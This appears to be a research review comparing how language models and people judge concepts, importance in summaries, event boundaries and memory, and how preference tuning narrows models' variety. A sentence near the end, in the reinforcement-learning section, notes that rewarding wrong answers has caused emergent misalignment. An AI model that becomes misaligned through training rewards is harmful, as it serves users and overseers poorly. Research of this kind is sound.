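Researchers briefly trained nine models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on synonyms. The synonyms came from each model's own 100 most likely predictions, which they filtered by similarity or by using a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They then compared the models' representations of sentences with people's similarity ratings in nine collections. The models trained on synonyms matched people's ratings better than both the original models and models given the same amount of ordinary extra training.

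Several controls support the idea that the synonyms themselves helped. Random sets of words worked less well, as did ordinary training on sentences in which synonyms replaced the original words. Giving more weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives made models better at predicting those words but did not improve similarity judgements as much as the synonyms did. Models trained with the new method were slightly worse at predicting text overall than those given ordinary extra training.

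The models probably didn't learn many new concepts from this. Using synonyms for just one word per passage was about as effective as using them for every suitable word, and a quarter of the training passages was nearly enough. The models had also generated the synonyms themselves. The training seems mainly to have made their representations reflect more strongly the similarities they could already detect. This fits earlier findings that the distances between a model's internal representations can match human judgments less well than its answers do.

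Synonyms are also only a small part of what people know about categories. "Robin" and "bird" are not synonyms, and a set containing "placed" and "put" has no most typical member. Better agreement about sentence similarity therefore doesn't show that the method would improve judgements of typicality or importance.

### Whether categories come before words

If a model learned only how individual words behave, any categories should emerge gradually as it learned which words behave alike. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for this gradual emergence in 450 snapshots from the training of GPT-2 small. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell" with verbs such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but the noun that follows is usually a person or group with verbs like "give" and a place with verbs like "go".

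At each snapshot, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions after "to the" differed from verb to verb. The two classes became distinct about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, represented by "speak" and "spray", both changes happened at the same time. With a simple method based on counting words, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstract categories first.

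Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no categories can produce the same order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate record for each verb and never uses what it knows about one verb to make predictions about another. It estimates the probability of each following word as

P(word) = (count + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words the learner has seen after the verb, V is the vocabulary size, and a larger k makes the learner respond more cautiously to new evidence. Suppose V is 1,000 and the learner has seen one word after "give". It assigns that word a probability of 50% if k is 0.001, but only 0.2% if k is 1.

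| k | Verb classes separate first | Individual verbs differ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

In the remaining simulations, the two changes happened together or the tests missed at least one of them. With a low k, verbs differ immediately because each happens to appear with different words at first. With a high k, chance differences have less effect, and the pattern shared by a class can emerge first. The tests also make this order easier to detect, because the test for classes only requires verbs to be consistently closer to their own class, however small the differences, while the test for individual verbs requires the differences to reach a fixed size.

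The order in which the changes appear is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-2 learns. GPT-2 may still not learn the way the simulated learner does, because it uses the same weights for every verb, so learning about "give" can change its predictions about "sell". Houghton and Kapatsinski cite evidence that transformers combine what they learn about a word with averages for its class, but they don't count this as proof of a separate abstract category. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate knowledge of a verb from knowledge of its class, since part of knowing how "give" behaves is knowing what it has in common with "sell".

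Testing a model on combinations it has never seen avoids some of these problems, because a learner that only stored what followed each familiar string would have no basis for predicting what follows a new one. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained 100 transformers on an artificial language whose categories contained narrower ones, then tested them on strings absent from the training data. The models first restricted their predictions to the broadest correct category, then to narrower ones. Their correct predictions for new strings are better evidence that they learned categories than the order in which the categories emerged.

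## What models treat as important, and which people they are compared with

A model that has learned a category and can apply it to new cases may still weigh the facts about its members quite differently from a person. Summaries reveal this because a ten-word summary has room for only one or two facts.

### Ten words or two hundred

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to summarise documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model short of space drops the least important information first, so the shortest summaries contain what the model treats as most important. The documents were 200 medical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. People rarely summarise a related-work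 or discussion section on its own, so the models had probably seen few such summaries to imitate.

To compare summaries of different documents, the researchers needed a common list of topics:

1. GPT-4o read sample summaries and wrote questions that most documents of the same type would answer, such as what treatment a trial tested.
2. The researchers merged questions that asked for the same information, which left between 10 and 21 for each type of document.
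3. A second model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims.
4. A third model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

A summary's score on a question is the share of the claims in the full answer that the summary supports. If it supports two of five claims, the score is 0.4.

The models had a clear order of priority. For medical trials, even the 10-word summaries covered the study's topic and the condition it treated well, while the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model was also consistent about which claims it included when it summarized the same document repeatedly. Agreement was around 0.80 for medical abstracts and 0.75 for the other documents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different models made broadly similar choices,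 and models from the same family were not consistently more alike than models from different families.

How often a topic appeared in the medical abstracts did not by itself predict whether the models kept it. Adverse effects appeared in 26% of the abstracts and biological markers in 40%, yet the summaries consistently covered both when an abstract mentioned them. These percentages describe the sample of abstracts, not the text the models were trained on. Medical writing as a whole may discuss adverse effects constantly, so the models could still have learned partly from frequency that they are important.

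### Eighteen experts

Trienes and colleagues then asked 18 experts, including three physicians for the medical trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They also asked the models for ratings. This table gives average rank correlations with the experts' ratings for some of the models, and for summaries and ratings produced at random:

| Measure | Random | OLMo | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
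|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the summaries keep | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| What the model rates as important | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that models' priorities match people's only weakly. The correlation between what models kept in their summaries and what people considered important was at most 0.35, and GPT-4o's summaries did barely better than random ones. GPT-4o's ratings were much closer to the experts', so it seems to have learned something about what experts value that its summaries don't reflect. The correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries never exceeded 0.56.

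However, the experts often disagreed with one another too:

| Documents | Questions | Experts | Average correlation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 10 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Medical trials | 21 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Computational linguistics | 14 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Astrophysics | 13 | 5 | 0.16 |

These four figures average 0.37. By that standard, Llama's summaries matched an expert's ratings about as well as another expert's ratings did, and GPT-4o's ratings matched them better. In astrophysics, the experts barely agreed, so no set of priorities could have matched them all well. But the models also matched people only weakly in fields where experts agreed more, so expert disagreement can't fully explain the weak match. The individual correlations are also imprecise, because some fields had as few as ten questions.

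The researchers' scoring method creates another difficulty. They compared the models with experts using the 200-word summaries, because those matched the experts best on average. The medical abstracts averaged only 290 words, so even a 200-word summary with randomly chosen contents would leave out relatively little. The score also depends on how many claims an answer contains. All three physicians gave the question about significant statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries scored the equivalent of 2.5. The models may have neglected these results, but a summary that reported only the main result would also have scored badly, because a full answer lists many.

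Sometimes the disagreement between experts and models may depend on who the reader is. Astrophysicists gave an average rating of 2.4 to the question of what wider field a study contributes to, partly because an expert reader could fill that in. The equivalent rating from the models' summaries was 4.6. A newcomer to astrophysics would need this context, so both ratings could be right for different readers.

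Other differences between people's and models' summaries do suggest that models select less. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that people compress a document more than models do and are more willing to rearrange it. Moving a point from the end of a document to the beginning of a summary involves deciding that the reader needs it first, and a model that keeps closer to the original order leaves more of those decisions to the document's author.

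### Where one event ends and another begins

Psychologists have studied how people divide stories into events, because this affects what they remember. According to *Classification of decomposed neural data in memory networks and LLM-based stimuli processing* (2026), people are more likely to forget information that comes just before a change of scene, and they tend to recall details from the same scene together.

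In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 transcripts of three recorded stories and asked it to start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. People had listened to the recordings and pressed a key at the same kind of boundary. The human consensus was the set of moments when many people pressed the key at about the same time.

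| Story | Boundaries in the human consensus | GPT-3's events | GPT-3's events when asked for long ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman" | 19 or 20 | 23 | 14 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 88 | 59 |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 139 | 76 |

GPT-3 divided the two longer stories into much smaller segments than the human consensus, but people also varied widely. In the seven-and-a-half-minute "Pieman", individuals marked from 3 to 86 boundaries.

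The researchers measured the share of sentence breaks on which two sets of boundaries disagreed. For people hearing "Pieman" for the first time, the average individual disagreed with the consensus on 28% of the breaks, and GPT-3 on 26%. They concluded that GPT-3 came closer to the shared human view than a typical person. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a listener who marked no boundaries would have scored better than both. The distances they report imply that the story has 94 sentence breaks, and that listener would have disagreed with the consensus on at most 19 of them, or 20%. The measure favors marking few boundaries, which also helps explain why GPT-3 scored better when identifying long events. Another of their tests provides better evidence. GPT-3's boundaries usually matched the consensus more closely than they did after the researchers shuffled the sentences.

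Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, repeated the experiment with newer models and three excerpts from Trevor Noah's memoir. Twenty people drew lines between the large events, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.0 each divided the same texts 20 times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the two lower temperatures, people's boundaries agreed with GPT-4's more than with other people's. Llama marked too many boundaries and matched people less well than GPT-4 did. Eleven other readers then saw the excerpts with lines already drawn, some at GPT-4's boundaries and some in the middle of events. They were confident that GPT-4's lines marked real boundaries and were, on average, undecided about the others.

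As with the word ratings, comparing a model with individuals favours the model, here because GPT-4's repeated answers at a low temperature are nearly identical. The readers' judgement is still good evidence that the model divides a story where people do. It does not show that the model can identify which event matters most, since someone could divide a murder mystery perfectly and then leave the murderer's name out of a summary.

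### The sentence, the scene and the chapter

In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) measured importance directly by having five people choose the most important sentence in each of 500 five-sentence stories. In one story, a tennis player faints after a serve hits him on the head, and the serve is the most important event because what follows would not make sense without it. The researchers ranked each story's sentences by how many people chose them. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions, and its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.53. When a second group of five people judged 50 of the stories, their ranking correlated with the first group's at 0.50.

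GPT-4.1 therefore predicted the group's choices about as well as another group did, though its ranking was less noisy because it came from ten answers per story instead of five. It did not reproduce the differences between people. The spread of answers, expressed as the number of equally popular sentences that would produce the same uncertainty, was 2.03 for people and 1.18 for GPT-4.1. On a typical story, people's choices were about as varied as an even split between two sentences, while the model almost always chose the same one.

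For longer texts, the researchers used 99 Wikipedia summaries of film plots, in which annotators had already marked five turning points. On average, both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 ranked a turning point above 76% of the other sentences in its part of the plot. Guessing would give 50%.

People also tend to accept a model's choice of main events. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) had a model pick the main events in 30 stories written by the OLMo model, and three people judged the choices. A majority accepted 91.9% of the model's choices but only 28.6% of the most plausible other passages. However, accepting a choice is easier than making one, and this test might not reveal an important event that the model overlooked. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance.

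Choosing the important scenes from a whole screenplay is harder. *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* (Bindal, Karan and colleagues, 2026) counted a scene as important if the film's Wikipedia plot summary covered it. In 50 films with 8,156 scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 46% of the important scenes, and 63% of the scenes it chose were important. A simple statistical classifier using features such as a scene's length and position found 59% of the important scenes, and 55% of the scenes it chose were important. The classifier had learned from hundreds of labelled films, while Gemini was given no examples.

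Part of Gemini's problem was that it selected about a quarter fewer scenes than the summaries covered. It may have ranked the scenes well but selected too few. Plot summaries are also a narrow standard because they record what moves the story forward, and they might omit a scene that audiences quote for decades. In a separate analysis, the strongest predictor of importance was how late a scene came in the film, and no feature of its language had nearly as strong an effect.

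*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's human-written summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper matched each summary sentence to the chapters that sentence described, to measure how much attention each chapter received. The models emphasized the ends of the novels more than the human summaries did. The models' wording overlapped with the human summary of the same novel only slightly more than human summaries of different novels overlapped with one another, so the models were not simply repeating Wikipedia.

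This result is the clearest sign that current models distribute importance differently from people, but its cause is uncertain. People often choose late sentences in short stories, and late scenes dominate plot summaries of films, so models may have learned a real human tendency and exaggerated it. Models may instead have trouble using the middle of a very long text, as earlier research found. In that case, they would neglect some chapters because they process them poorly, not because they rate them as unimportant.

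### What people forget

What people forget also shows what they find important, because a reader who retells a story a few minutes later keeps only part of it. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, participants read a short story, then reproduced it in as much detail as they could. In another, they repeated lists of digits. People repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 without error. The models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks.

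If a model retains the whole story, its recall doesn't show which parts it treats as important. It might still be able to predict what people would forget. The researchers tested this by telling the models to respond like human participants, and in another condition also reminding them that human memory is limited. These instructions made many models' retellings of stories more like people's but had little or no consistent effect on most other tasks. GPT-5.4 was no better at imitating human memory than less advanced models.

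Under a stricter method, a model could write only four short notes about what it had read and had to answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, although the models did not always forget the same kinds of thing. In a test with educational texts, the leading models without this restriction predicted that students would answer every comprehension question correctly, and they could not identify which texts students would remember best. Models had similar trouble rating how memorable sentences are.

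### How much people differ

All of these comparisons depend on a human standard, which is usually an average or a majority. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked how many versions of an ordinary concept that average might hide. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each the name of one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each question came up twice.

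When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. The researchers report that agreement between different people averaged only 50%, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That average is hard to interpret because the figures behind it cannot be simple percentages of matching answers. If a share p of people choose the first of two options, the chance that two random people agree is p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half, yet some words have reported figures as low as 33%.

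In their other, more informative analysis, the researchers used a statistical method that groups people whose answers to all 36 questions are similar, allowing for the inconsistency that individuals showed when they answered twice. The method adds a group only if the answers justify it. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The average chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

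These numbers may be somewhat too high or too low. People answered the repeated questions in the same session, so they may have remembered their earlier answers. That would make them seem more consistent than they are and produce too many groups. But 36 questions about ten items could miss many differences. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians, found a similar number of groups.

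In that experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. In the first experiment, someone who compares animals by where they live might find a penguin more like a seal than a chicken, while someone who compares them by ancestry would choose the chicken. Both would still call the penguin a bird. The variation Martí and colleagues found therefore concerns the structure of categories much more than their boundaries.

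People seem largely unaware that their concepts differ. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. Their guesses stayed at about two-thirds across most levels of actual agreement, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave. Writers who assume that readers share their concepts have little reason to explain them, so text may contain less evidence of the differences between people's concepts than of the concepts they share.

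### Which people

Differences between languages add to the differences between individuals. In *Where are the concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues (2015) point out that languages vary dramatically in how they divide the world with names. They argue that either ordinary concepts depend heavily on language or names are a poor guide to concepts. If concepts depend on language, a model trained mostly on English may learn English speakers' concepts rather than human concepts in general. If names are a poor guide, a model could use every name correctly and still group things differently from the people who use those names.

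GPT-4 separated light blue from dark blue when it answered in Russian, which suggests that one model can learn more than one system of color names. This result does not show whether the model also changes what it treats as important when it changes language.

The people in the studies of importance came from a small part of the world. The experts in Trienes and colleagues' study worked in the United States and Europe. The participants in the memory experiments were native English speakers living in the United States. Of the 20 people who divided Trevor Noah's memoir into events, 17 were women, aged between 18 and 33. Wikipedia editors wrote the summaries of films and novels. A model that matched all these groups perfectly might still emphasise the wrong things for a reader in Lagos or Jakarta.

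### Simulated crowds

If people differ this much, a model could represent them by reproducing the spread of their answers instead of the average. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this on ten open 7-billion-parameter models, simulating a population by asking each model the same questions many times. To vary the simulated people, they raised the temperature or began the prompt with a description of a person's race, gender, age, home town and job. As controls, they began the prompt with an unrelated sentence or the same kind of sentence with its words scrambled.

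In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with a word, for 199 words such as "chalk" and "fame". Varied answers alone would not show that the population contains different points of view, because every member might be choosing at random from the same wide range. The researchers therefore compared how much one person's two answers differed with how much different people's answers differed:

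d = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

Suppose one person's two colours for "fame" are typically 5 units apart and two people's colours are typically 25 units apart. Then d is 20/√2, or about 14, reflecting stable associations that individuals do not share with others. If both distances are 25, answers vary just as much between people, but d is 0. The human score was 15.82, and no model reached it.

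The models' answers were also more conventional than people's. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose many colours, while the models chose a few that were easy to explain, such as green for "jealousy". Phrases like "green with envy" are common in text, but people seldom write down their private associations. For "skin", however, some of the models gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who mostly chose light tones. A model that matched the participants more closely on this word would have represented humanity less well.

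The other task used Martí and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a simulated population held more than one version of each concept. Most models fell short of Murthy and colleagues' human benchmarks of 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. But Martí and colleagues put the chance of a single shared concept near zero for every word, which implies benchmarks close to 1 and an even larger shortfall. The models also generally failed to show more variety about politicians than about animals.

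Describing a person in the prompt did not solve the problem. Unrelated or scrambled sentences increased diversity more than the descriptions did, which suggests that the models were responding to noise rather than to information about the person. Murthy and colleagues suggest that race or gender may not explain well why people's concepts differ.

### Tuning on preferences

Murthy and colleagues compared pairs of models in which one had been further trained on preferences. The tuned models were generally less diverse, although the Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. Tuning lowered the colour score by about half a point, which is small given that people score nearly 16. It also lowered the probability of finding more than one version of a concept by about 8 percentage points.

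Preference tuning starts with comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In a common method, a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

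new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where a smaller β allows a larger change. Take the page about a rare parrot that is dying out. Suppose that a model would begin its summary with the wingspan 80% of the time and with the parrot's decline 20% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer the summary that begins with the decline. The odds among raters are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If β is 0.2, tuning multiplies the model's odds of beginning with the decline by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model now does so about 65% of the time.

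In this example, tuning replaces a priority learned from text with one learned from raters, and most readers would welcome the change. But if the model had started out evenly divided, tuning would have made it begin with the decline 88% of the time, although only 60% of raters wanted this. A single score for each answer cannot represent two groups with different priorities, and strong tuning makes the model favor the majority's choice almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Real training only approximates these formulas, but they show how a model could become less representative of raters while giving answers they like more.

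Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions agreed better with people's average similarity judgements, whereas Murthy and colleagues found less variety after preference tuning. These findings are compatible because a model can move closer to the average while losing the spread around it, and the two studies also examined different training stages. Chlapanis and colleagues, however, found that models without post-training listed associations somewhat more as people do.

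It also matters who supplies the preferences used for tuning. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) asked models to choose between human summaries and summaries by other models. They rarely chose the human summary, and most favoured the model's summary more strongly when the two had less in common. If models like these supplied the preferences, training could unintentionally move a model's priorities away from people's.

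In four of Murthy and colleagues' five pairs of models, the tuning used preferences that came from AI. The fifth used human preferences, but its untuned model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left its results out. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence about tuning on human preferences. The models also had 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not behave like current ones.

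### Reinforcement learning

The same pairs can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Three of the five used a method that learns directly from the comparisons instead. In the only usable pair that involved reinforcement learning, both models had received it, one more than the other.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, often on math or programming problems where a computer can check the answer. The reward doesn't depend on which facts a reader would want first, so any change in what the model treats as important would be a side effect. Side effects can be large, though. For example, rewarding wrong answers has caused emergent misalignment.

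The available comparisons don't show that training models to reason has made their sense of importance more human. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4.1 at finding the turning points in film plots. In Wang and colleagues' memory experiments, models scored near the maximum whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. But these models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparisons cannot show what reinforcement learning changed. Researchers could separate the effects of each training stage by saving a copy of one model after each stage and asking every copy for the same 10-word summaries.
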